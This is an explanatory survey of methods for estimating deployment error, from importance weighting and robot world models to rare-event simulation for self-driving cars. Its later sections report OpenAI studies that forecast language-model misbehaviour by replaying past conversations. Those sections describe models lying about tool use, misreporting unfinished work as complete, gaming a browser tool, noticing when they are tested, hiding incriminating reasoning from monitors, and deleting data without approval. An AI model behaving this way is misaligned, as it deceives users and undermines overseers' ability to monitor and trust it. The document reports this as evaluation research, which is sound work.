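A team that can do a few real runs can avoid episode weights. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated runs with a few paired runs, which the team does both in the simulator and on the real robot. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs, and in 50 paired runs the real robot succeeds eight percentage points less often than the simulated one. The corrected estimate is 72%. The paired runs have to be a fair sample of deployment conditions, and their number limits how precise the correction can be.

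The older estimators can do badly on language-model agents. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to rank agents on four benchmarks, including online shopping and household tasks, using only logs from other agents. They varied each agent's quality by replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. The episode weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

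A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and −1 means a reversed one. Averaged over six set-ups, the rank correlation was −0.61 for ordinary weighting and −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator. Dividing by the sum of the weights gave 0.48, partly because of ties between numbers too small for the computer to represent. Liu, Xiong and colleagues instead trained a world model on the logs and ran each new agent inside it, which gave 0.82.

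This is encouraging, but five of the six set-ups compared only five agents, which differed mainly in how randomly they acted. The method also ranks agents without showing that their predicted scores are accurate. The original problem now applies to the world model, which has to be right about situations that the new agents reach but the logged agents may not have reached.

### Situations the data do not contain

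Reweighting cannot account for situations that are missing from the logged data. If D_log(x) is zero, w(x) is undefined and x contributes nothing to the estimate. If such situations make up a share u of deployment and the weighted average from the rest is A, the true deployment error can be anywhere from A to A + u. With A = 3% and u = 5%, for example, it is between 3% and 8%. Only new data or outside knowledge can narrow this range.

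The weights can help show whether the logs miss some deployment cases. Correct weights average 1 over the logs if the logs cover all of deployment, and 1 − u if they miss a fraction u of it. Dividing by the sum of the weights hides this shortfall, so a team should check the average first. It should also check the classifier's estimate of the probability that each deployment input came from deployment rather than the logs. Inputs with a probability near 1 have almost no similar cases in the logs, even if every logged case has an ordinary weight.

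*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulator's developers released 10,000 rows of recordings, covering 200 seconds of trotting. Singh trained simulators on these recordings, trained walking policies inside three of them, and ran the policies in a separate physics model. All three policies fell in every one of 80 episodes, although they had fallen in at most 0.2% of episodes in the learned simulators. Reweighting the recordings could not have revealed this problem, because they contain no falls.

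Measuring the distance to the recorded training data would have helped. In simulation, the failed policies reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from that data than those of a policy that walks well. The ratio was 1.9 for a policy that was trained in the developers' own simulator and fell in only a tenth of episodes. This comparison covers only a few policies, and Singh made it after seeing them fall.

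A novelty detector automates such a check for images. The detector in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) is a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the world model. This network compresses each image and then reconstructs it, accurately for familiar states and poorly for unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction error measures novelty. As a test, a team could find the error that only 1% of held-out training states exceed, then report how many of the planner's queried states exceed it.

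Jing and Boularias instead used the detector during planning by adding the reconstruction errors of a plan's predicted states to its cost. This keeps the planner closer to the data, which also makes its deployment distribution easier to test. With the best setting for each task, the final distance from the goal fell from 1.394 to 1.014 when a robot moved a rope and from 9.228 to 5.372 when it moved a cloth. For a pile of granules, the distance fell only from 0.391 to 0.362, and a different setting made the result worse than using no detector. Each figure is an average over only five scenes. The penalty also discourages good plans that pass through unfamiliar states.

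A detector can't establish that the model is right about familiar states. It checks only the predicted state, so if the model predicts that a robot is still walking when it should have fallen, the prediction looks ordinary. In Singh's audit, the model's own uncertainty, measured by disagreement between several copies of the predictor, ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected of a well-calibrated estimate. Such a measure can help a team choose which states to check first, but it doesn't give the size of the error.

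### Oversampling failures on purpose

With a simulator, testers can generate rare failures more often than they occur in deployment and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters. A thousand ordinary simulations have only about a 10% chance of including such a case. With tilted sampling, a tester makes the dangerous manoeuvre happen in one encounter out of ten and weights each of these cases by 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If about 100 of the 1,000 simulations include the manoeuvre and 20 of those end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or two per 100,000 encounters.

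The formula is the same as for logged data, but here the important cases have small weights because the tester has made them common. In the shelf example, by contrast, ten important cases each counted 30 times.

Stratification is simpler. The tester divides situations into groups, runs a chosen number of tests in each, and averages the groups' error rates, weighting each by the group's share of deployment. If the warehouse team could run 500 tests at crowded shelves and 500 elsewhere, the standard error of its estimate would fall from about 4.6 percentage points to 0.7. Bishop and Povyakalo's minimum number of tests for each class of reactor emergency follows the same principle.

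Splitting is useful when a failure develops in stages. The tester defines a series of levels that lead towards the failure, saves the states of simulations that reach the first level, and starts new simulations from them. The estimated probability of failure is the product of the fractions of simulations that get from each level to the next. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) notes that this estimate is unbiased under ideal independent sampling.

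Splitting would suit Beacon well, where random play reaches the final guess once in 65,536 games. Both players survive a round with probability 1/4. A tester could start 100 random games, save the 25 or so that survive the first round, start 100 new games from those positions, and repeat this each round. After eight rounds and only 800 short runs, about 25 games would have reached the final guess, where the tester could check the faulty program.

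Splitting requires a simulator that can save and restore its state, and a score that measures progress towards the failure. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) reports that the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on the choice of score levels. Splitting helps little with failures that come without warning, such as a sensor cutting out.

### A crash-rate estimate for a self-driving system

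Driving researchers have long used tilted sampling. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used it to estimate accident rates on a simulated highway 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary simulation. A more recent study from the University of Michigan and other institutions applies it to city driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* (2026) reports the results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system.

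The researchers first built simulated traffic that behaves like human drivers. Each simulated driver occasionally fails to notice a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted the rates of these errors until the mix of crash types matched real records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data. This agreement is less impressive because they tuned the simulation to crash data, but it gives the test a sensible baseline.

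Next, they made the traffic more dangerous. At each moment, the method calculates a score for every nearby vehicle:

criticality = Σ over manoeuvres of P(manoeuvre) × P(crash | manoeuvre).

The first probability comes from the model of human traffic. The second comes from a model of how a human driver would respond, because the testers treat the self-driving system as a black box. The vehicle with the highest score makes dangerous manoeuvres more often than it naturally would, while the others behave normally. To weight a run, the testers divide the natural probability by the altered probability at each step and multiply the results. Changing only one vehicle at a time limits how much this product varies, since every unaltered vehicle contributes a factor of 1.

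Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test track over 936 hours of computing. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also exposed faults nobody had been looking for. For example, when another car edged slightly into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path and got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it.

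A system that crashes about once every 330 miles would soon crash in ordinary simulation too. The method is more useful for a system that crashes about as rarely as human drivers do, which would need about 33 million miles of ordinary simulation to produce 100 crashes. The estimate excludes perception errors because the researchers gave Autoware the true positions of other vehicles.

Testers who use a human driver to predict which manoeuvres are dangerous also fail to oversample those that a human would handle easily but that confuse the software. They may even sample them less often than they occur in natural traffic. A crash that follows such a manoeuvre then has a much larger weight than the others. If one or two crashes make up most of the estimated rate, testers need more runs or a different choice of manoeuvres.

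### Searching for failures without estimating their probability

Some newer methods find failures quickly but don't estimate how often they would occur. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial truck planner in simulations where a car cuts in and the truck's sensors misjudge the car's position. Ordinary simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to choose harmful sensor errors, caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. Sensor errors generated by a diffusion model trained for the purpose caused collisions in 3.1% of runs.

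Neither percentage is a crash rate. The 2,000 runs without a crash put the crash rate at no more than 0.15%, with 95% confidence, for that scenario and level of sensor noise, and the searches show that the rate is not zero. The diffusion model found fewer collisions but was arguably more informative, because its sensor errors were far more likely to occur and its failures were more varied. Adaptive stress testing tends to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. However, four of the diffusion model's nine collisions were physically unavoidable by the time the truck could respond.

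*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of search to learned world models that turn random noise into a video of what might follow from a robot's actions. It adjusts the noise until a vision-language model judges that a chosen event, such as a spill or collision, is likely to appear in the video. It also keeps the noise statistically typical so that the video stays plausible. This raised the share of serious outcomes detected from 54% to 94%. When the robot used the results to avoid risky actions, its success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

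The search can find only outcomes that the world model can generate. A model trained on recordings without falls may have no noise setting that produces a fall. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared failures in seven world models with failures in simulated and real robot tasks, and found that they differed substantially in how, at what stage and under what conditions they occurred. A search inside a world model can therefore suggest what to test on the real system, but finding no failures is weak evidence that the system is safe.

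### Choosing a method

Methods that estimate deployment error from logs need no new runs, but their estimates depend on which situations the logs contain. Simulation can supply the missing situations, but this helps only if the simulator models them accurately.

| Method | What it needs | What it estimates | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Logged outcomes, plus group shares or a sample of deployment inputs | Average error in deployment | A small effective sample size, or weights that average well below 1 |
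| Episode weights | Logged episodes and both policies' action probabilities | A new policy's average score | Nearly all the weight is on one or two episodes |
| State-visit ratios | Logged transitions and a learned ratio | Average error or reward per step | Often no visible sign, so the ratio needs its own check |
| Doubly robust estimation | Action ratios, and a model fitted on separate data | A new policy's score and the model's bias | Corrections that are large and vary widely |
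| Simulation corrected by real runs | A simulator and a few paired real runs | Real success rate | A wide interval |
| Novelty detection | The model's training data and a sample of deployment inputs | The share of deployment unlike the data | Alarms on harmless states, and none on wrong predictions that look familiar |
| Stratification | Group shares and the ability to run tests in every group | Error overall and by group | Very different results within one group |
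| Tilted sampling | A simulator with known probabilities | Probability of a rare failure | One or two failures make up most of the estimate |
| Splitting | A simulator that can restart from saved states, and a measure of progress | Probability of a failure that develops in stages | Repeated estimates disagree, or no run reaches the next level |
| Failure search | A simulator or world model, and a score to optimise | Examples of failures, without a probability | The same failure repeatedly, or only implausible ones |

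## Replaying past use to forecast a new model's behaviour

A company about to release a language model has much the same problem as the warehouse team. It has logs of an old model's conversations and wants to know how often the new model will misbehave. But the company can test more easily, because it only has to run the new model to see how it would continue a recorded conversation, whereas somebody has to push a box to learn what the push does.

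OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on four releases of the GPT-5 series, using ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

In the earlier notation, x is a conversation up to the user's latest message, and e(x) is the chance that the model's next reply is bad. Replay measures e(x) by running the new model, but takes D(x), how common each conversation is, from the old model's traffic. This gives every logged conversation an importance weight of 1, which assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one.

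### From old conversations to a frozen forecast

The researchers first draw a uniform random sample of user messages from the old model's traffic. For each one, they delete everything in the conversation after that message and call what remains the prefix. The candidate model then writes the next reply. If a user asked GPT-5.2 about taxes, got an answer and asked a follow-up question that was then sampled, the prefix would contain all three messages, and GPT-5.4 would answer the follow-up.

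An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each behaviour, old or new, the researchers write a grader, which is a prompt that has another language model judge whether the last reply shows the behaviour. The share of replies flagged is the forecast for that behaviour. The researchers freeze the graders and forecasts, then run the same graders on the new model's real conversations after the release.

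Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour, of which eleven were disallowed or unsafe content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts, software that calls the model directly, and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore apply only to conversations of the kind sampled.

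The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. On 20 April, after the release, they replaced these with the main forecasts, which came from a more realistic simulation. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content uses deliberately difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. A developer can run these prompts on the old and new models and predict that whichever fails more often will also misbehave more in use.

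Replay and the difficult prompts can be compared in nine categories across three releases, which gives 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 27 cases, replay was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, but that figure is based on only 13 cases. Replay's five extra successes all came from two categories, extremism (three) and violent wrongdoing (two). No model failed any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so those prompts could only predict a tie, which counted as wrong. Extremism was also very rare. GPT-5.1's rate was 2.0 per 100,000 replies, or about four in a sample of 200,000. Replay still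 did better, and it needed no special set of prompts for each category. Across all 20 categories, including those with no difficult prompts for comparison, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

### Replay against a forecast of no change

A developer could also forecast that each behaviour will stay as common as it was with the last model. The table compares this forecast with the one from replay for eight of the 20 categories. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

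| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate (forecast of no change) | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
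| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence for replay, because a forecast gets a high correlation just for ranking common behaviours above rare ones, and the previous model's rates already do that. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for predicting no change from the previous model.

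Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat the forecast of no change. Their score for a forecast p, when graders flag K of N replies, was

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count more probable. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the hypothesis failed (p = 0.66).

A few behaviours that were common or badly predicted dominated that average. Replay gained a lot on lying about tools, which it correctly predicted would triple, and lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts. Its next largest loss was on calculator hacking.

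Replay was more accurate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This pattern is partly automatic, because a forecast of no change is always off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much. However, a forecast of no change can never provide a warning, and a developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know that the rate of lying about tools was about to triple.

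Replay also gave better numerical forecasts than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The original March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

### Splitting the error in two

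Calculator hacking is when a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. Replay predicted that its rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find out where such errors come from, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own traffic after release. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it answers prefixes from its own, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then

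r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor on the right is the prefix error. Both of its rates use the same model and test software, so only the conversations differ. The second factor is the environment error, the difference between the test software and the live product on conversations from the same traffic.

The largest prefix error in any category was about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight (20.7/2.5) in the 20.7-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between how the test software and the live product generated replies, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also depends on the browser tool, so its rate could easily change if the test handles that tool differently.

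The environment contributed most to the largest errors, which is encouraging because engineers can work on the test software but can't control what users will ask. The environment and prefix errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel, in which case fixing one makes the forecast worse. The prefix errors come from releases a few months apart that people used in similar ways, so these errors may be larger for a model that attracts new kinds of use.

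More recent prefixes might reduce the prefix error. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) during those weeks, so changes in what users asked may explain only part of the variation.

### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A test on realistic prompts can still mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The traditional tests included a coding benchmark, a mathematics competition and tests for deceptive scheming. The main clues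 were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations, similar to the figure for real ones. This shows that replayed conversations look no more like tests than real ones do, but not that a model would be unable to tell the two apart side by side.

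A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested, so Williams and colleagues also had monitors read its reasoning. Thoughts about oversight or grading appeared in 62% to 76% of the tests for misalignment and in 0.12% of real conversations. Explicit statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of those tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

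Newer models seem more likely to suspect that replayed coding tasks are tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share in the original traffic was 0.76%, though that traffic came from several models. A reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* lists tool errors and unexpected file changes as triggers for this awareness. Both also happen in real work, so removing them would make the test less realistic.

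### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to replay than chats. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read files, run programs or contact other services, and the files and services will have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools, returning what each command would probably have produced. They gave it the transcript of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. The copy of the code is especially useful because the simulator can run many commands on it and return the actual output.

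In the test of realism, a judge model saw the shared beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Giving the simulator all four aids raised the rate at which the judge picked the simulated ending from 11.6% to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The tasks came from about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees for which the complete state of the code was available. Work that depends on systems nobody can reconstruct may be harder to simulate.

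A result near 50% shows only that this judge couldn't tell the difference. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated ending won 42% of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Both the judge and the tested models had changed, so it isn't clear which change made the simulation easier to spot.

### Forecasts for later releases

OpenAI still uses the method but now compares one simulation with another. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares the rates from replays with GPT-5.6 Sol to those from replays with GPT-5.5, so that any bias the test software adds to both rates cancels out.

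In the GPT-5.4 results, replay put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6 per 100,000 and GPT-5.4's at 36.5, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4, much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But this correction works only if replay's bias is the same for both models. For non-violent wrongdoing, it would have changed the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, when the real rate was 11.4.

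For GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, the simulations suggested four notable changes. The largest increase was in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two of the four changes could be due to chance. The environment error had shrunk to a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment.

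However, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. It had already warned in the GPT-5.5 system card that user traffic and its own internal processing drift over time. This is a serious gap, since one of the method's main advantages is that forecasts can be compared with outcomes. Developers can score an old forecast only if they keep measuring outcomes the way they did when they made it.

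One forecast for coding agents was roughly checked against real use. Simulations of OpenAI's internal use predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of real internal use then found an increase of similar size.

For GPT-6 Astra, the simulation instead predicted a drop in such actions. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop of 53%. Suspicion of being tested probably doesn't explain this, because the drop was slightly larger (57%) on tasks where neither model voiced any. But the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there. Misbehaviour that the monitor missed could therefore account for some of the drop.

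The same difficulty affects every rate in these studies. The forecast and the outcome come from the same graders, so the two can agree closely even when the graders are wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than others, so a larger share of the replies it flags are false alarms.

### Public conversations as a substitute

OpenAI ran these validations on its own models, and outsiders don't have the private traffic needed to repeat them. Williams and colleagues therefore tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published.

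Forecasts for three GPT-5 models based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Conversations that were two or three years old were therefore still useful for forecasting, but they are weak evidence for choosing between similar models.

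*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat prompts also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though the conversations predate the behaviour. Old prompts can therefore reveal a new fault if the fault doesn't depend on a new kind of request.

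Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with tools and multi-step work than in the rest. WildChat contains little of that work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning behind it expressed doubt.

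Public prompts allow comparisons between different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 look for misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97).

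Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both scores mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals. This is a more cautious explanation than the other possibility, that ordinary chats reveal a model's tendency towards serious misconduct. The judge is also an OpenAI model, so it might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out this bias, because o3 is an OpenAI model too. Nobody has compared the WildChat rates of other companies' models with the rates in their real traffic, so the ranking is untested as a forecast for those models.

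### New uses, adapting users and rare failures

Replay can't include requests that people have not yet made. If a new model can control a web browser and the old one could not, the old logs will contain few requests to book a flight. D_log(x) is zero in these cases, so replaying more of the same logs won't help. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in what a model can do.

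Each replay also stops after one reply. In real use, the user reacts to that reply, and the conversation may develop in ways it never would have with the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The prefix error of at most 2.5-fold gives some further reassurance because it already includes some adaptation by users, since GPT-5.4's own traffic includes conversations that its earlier replies had shaped. But that traffic covers only the second and third weeks after release, so it would show little of users slowly coming to depend on the model or learning over months how to get around its refusals.

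A simulation can miss rare failures if its sample is too small. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A service with a billion conversations would still produce about 100 of them. OpenAI puts the practical limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Stratified sampling with a correction could lower that limit if at least some of the old prefixes can trigger the failure.

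The limit is higher for misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for, because an audit has to detect it first. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new type of misbehaviour. Under their assumptions, this rules out, with 95% confidence, any new type more common than about one in 35,000 replies. One assumption is that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this is a test on calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which was unusually common and already known to the researchers.

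## Choosing between prediction error and task performance as the score

Even when a test set matches deployment exactly, evaluators must still choose what to measure on it. Suppose a robot can make one of three pushes, worth 10, 4 and 2 points. The planner estimates their values as 7, 1 and −1 with one world model, and as 10, 4 and 11 with another. The average error is 3 points in both cases. With the first model, every estimate is 3 points too low, so the planner still picks the best push. With the second, two estimates are exact but the estimate for the worst push is 9 points too high, so the planner picks that push.

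A tester could weight prediction errors by their effect on decisions, or report the kind of situation with the highest error, instead of averaging the errors. They could also ignore prediction error and compare the planner's results with those of a planner that has the true dynamics.

| Score | What it detects | What it costs | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | Faults that affect many situations | Recorded outcomes only | Hides rare decisive errors and counts harmless ones |
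| Error weighted by its effect on decisions | Errors that change which plan looks best | Real outcomes of several plans from the same state | Changes with the plans in the comparison |
| Worst-region error | Faults concentrated in one kind of situation | Enough tests in every region | Misses faults the regions don't isolate, and can fail a model for a harmless one |
| Task success compared with the true dynamics | Any fault that changes results | Hundreds or thousands of complete runs | Mixes the model's faults with the planner's |

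### What a pass mark of 99.9% lets through

Aguilar Martín produced a real example of a hidden decisive error while trying to repair programs for army5x5a. One program matched the true game on 99.96% of its test transitions but still lacked the material rule. It scored 0.28 per game against a planner with the true rules, where an equal player would score 0.5. The 0.28 is a rough estimate because it comes from only 30 games.

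This program would pass at a mark of 99.9%, since its error rate is 0.04% and the mark allows 0.1%. In a test of 10,000 transitions, it makes four errors on average and is allowed ten, so it passes 99.7% of the time if the errors are independent. Enlarging the test to 100,000 transitions makes a pass almost certain, because the program makes about 40 errors and is allowed 100. With a pass mark of 100%, it would fail a test of 10,000 transitions 98% of the time. The backgammon program that lost more than nine games in ten had an accuracy of 99.93%, so it would also have passed at 99.9%.

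The harm from a 0.04% error rate depends on how the errors are spread over games. If no game contains more than one error, the errors affect 2% of games with 50 transitions, 20% of games with 500, and every game with 2,500. A fixed pass mark for the error rate is therefore more lenient for longer games.

A tester can instead work backwards from an acceptable loss. The chance of at least one bad query in a game is at most the expected number of bad queries, which is the number of queries n times the error rate on queried transitions. The loss in play can't exceed that chance, so an error rate of at most ε/n keeps the loss to at most ε. In a 50-move game, one player makes about 25 moves, and at 600 simulations per move its search makes at least 15,000 queries. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 points this way would take an accuracy of about 99.99993% on those queries.

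Showing that an average is this high takes millions of test transitions. Counting the games that contain any bad query is easier, as in the earlier test with reference games. Neither approach works for latent models, because nearly all their predictions are slightly wrong and somebody has to decide which errors matter.

### Objective mismatch

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. The model is trained to predict the next state, but the controller uses it to maximise reward, so better predictions do not necessarily lead to higher reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem and names it objective mismatch.

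In older work, control engineers had less reason to worry about this because they assumed they could collect practically unlimited data from every part of the state space and fit a model that was accurate everywhere. A learning agent collects limited data, mostly near the paths it already takes.

Lambert and colleagues compared prediction quality with reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. They measured prediction quality by likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the outcomes that occurred. Models with a higher likelihood on recordings of expert behaviour tended to earn more reward, though with many exceptions. Likelihood on data spread over the whole state space had no clear relationship with reward.

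Testing on the right distribution matters, but another experiment shows that it isn't enough. Lambert and colleagues took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. They measured the likelihood on states that came up while the controller was running, the kind of data the previous sections recommend. The altered model's plans looked much like a normal model's, except for one peak in the control signal. Because the researchers searched for this model on purpose, the experiment shows that such models exist but not how often ordinary training produces them.

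Newer models show a similar mismatch without any tampering. In the *stable-worldmodel* experiments (May 2026), Maes and colleagues ran a planner on Push-T in four settings with 256 trajectories each. The trajectories came from:

- the expert data used for training
- expert data held out from training
- random play
- random play with changed colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds

Prediction error was higher in the less familiar settings. Within each setting, however, successful and failed plans had largely overlapping errors, so no cut-off would have separated them well. This was true of both LeWorldModel and PLDM, another latent model.

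Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the error, cause the failures. Another possible explanation is that the average counts errors in irrelevant parts of the image as much as errors in the block's position. In either case, a success rate measures the failures directly. In a separate test, changing only the background colour cut LeWorldModel's success rate from 50.8% to 6.0%. PLDM had the same drop, but changing the agent's shape did not lower its success rate.

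Prediction error can even rank models in the wrong order for a task. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) discusses three saved versions of LeWorldModel trained to navigate between two rooms. The versions with better one-step predictions were better at reaching nearby goals, but the least accurate version was the best at reaching distant ones. The paper attributes this to the objective that the planner optimises. Three versions of one model are a small sample.

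### Visual quality and closed-loop success

World models that generate video are often judged by how good the video looks. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether the videos help a simulated agent complete tasks. At each step, one program proposes several plans, the video model generates a video of what the agent would see under each, and another program chooses a plan. The agent carries out some or all of that plan, then the process repeats. The four tasks were identifying a partly hidden object (551 episodes), finding the place where a photograph was taken (144), answering questions about a building (184) and moving objects with a robot arm (200).

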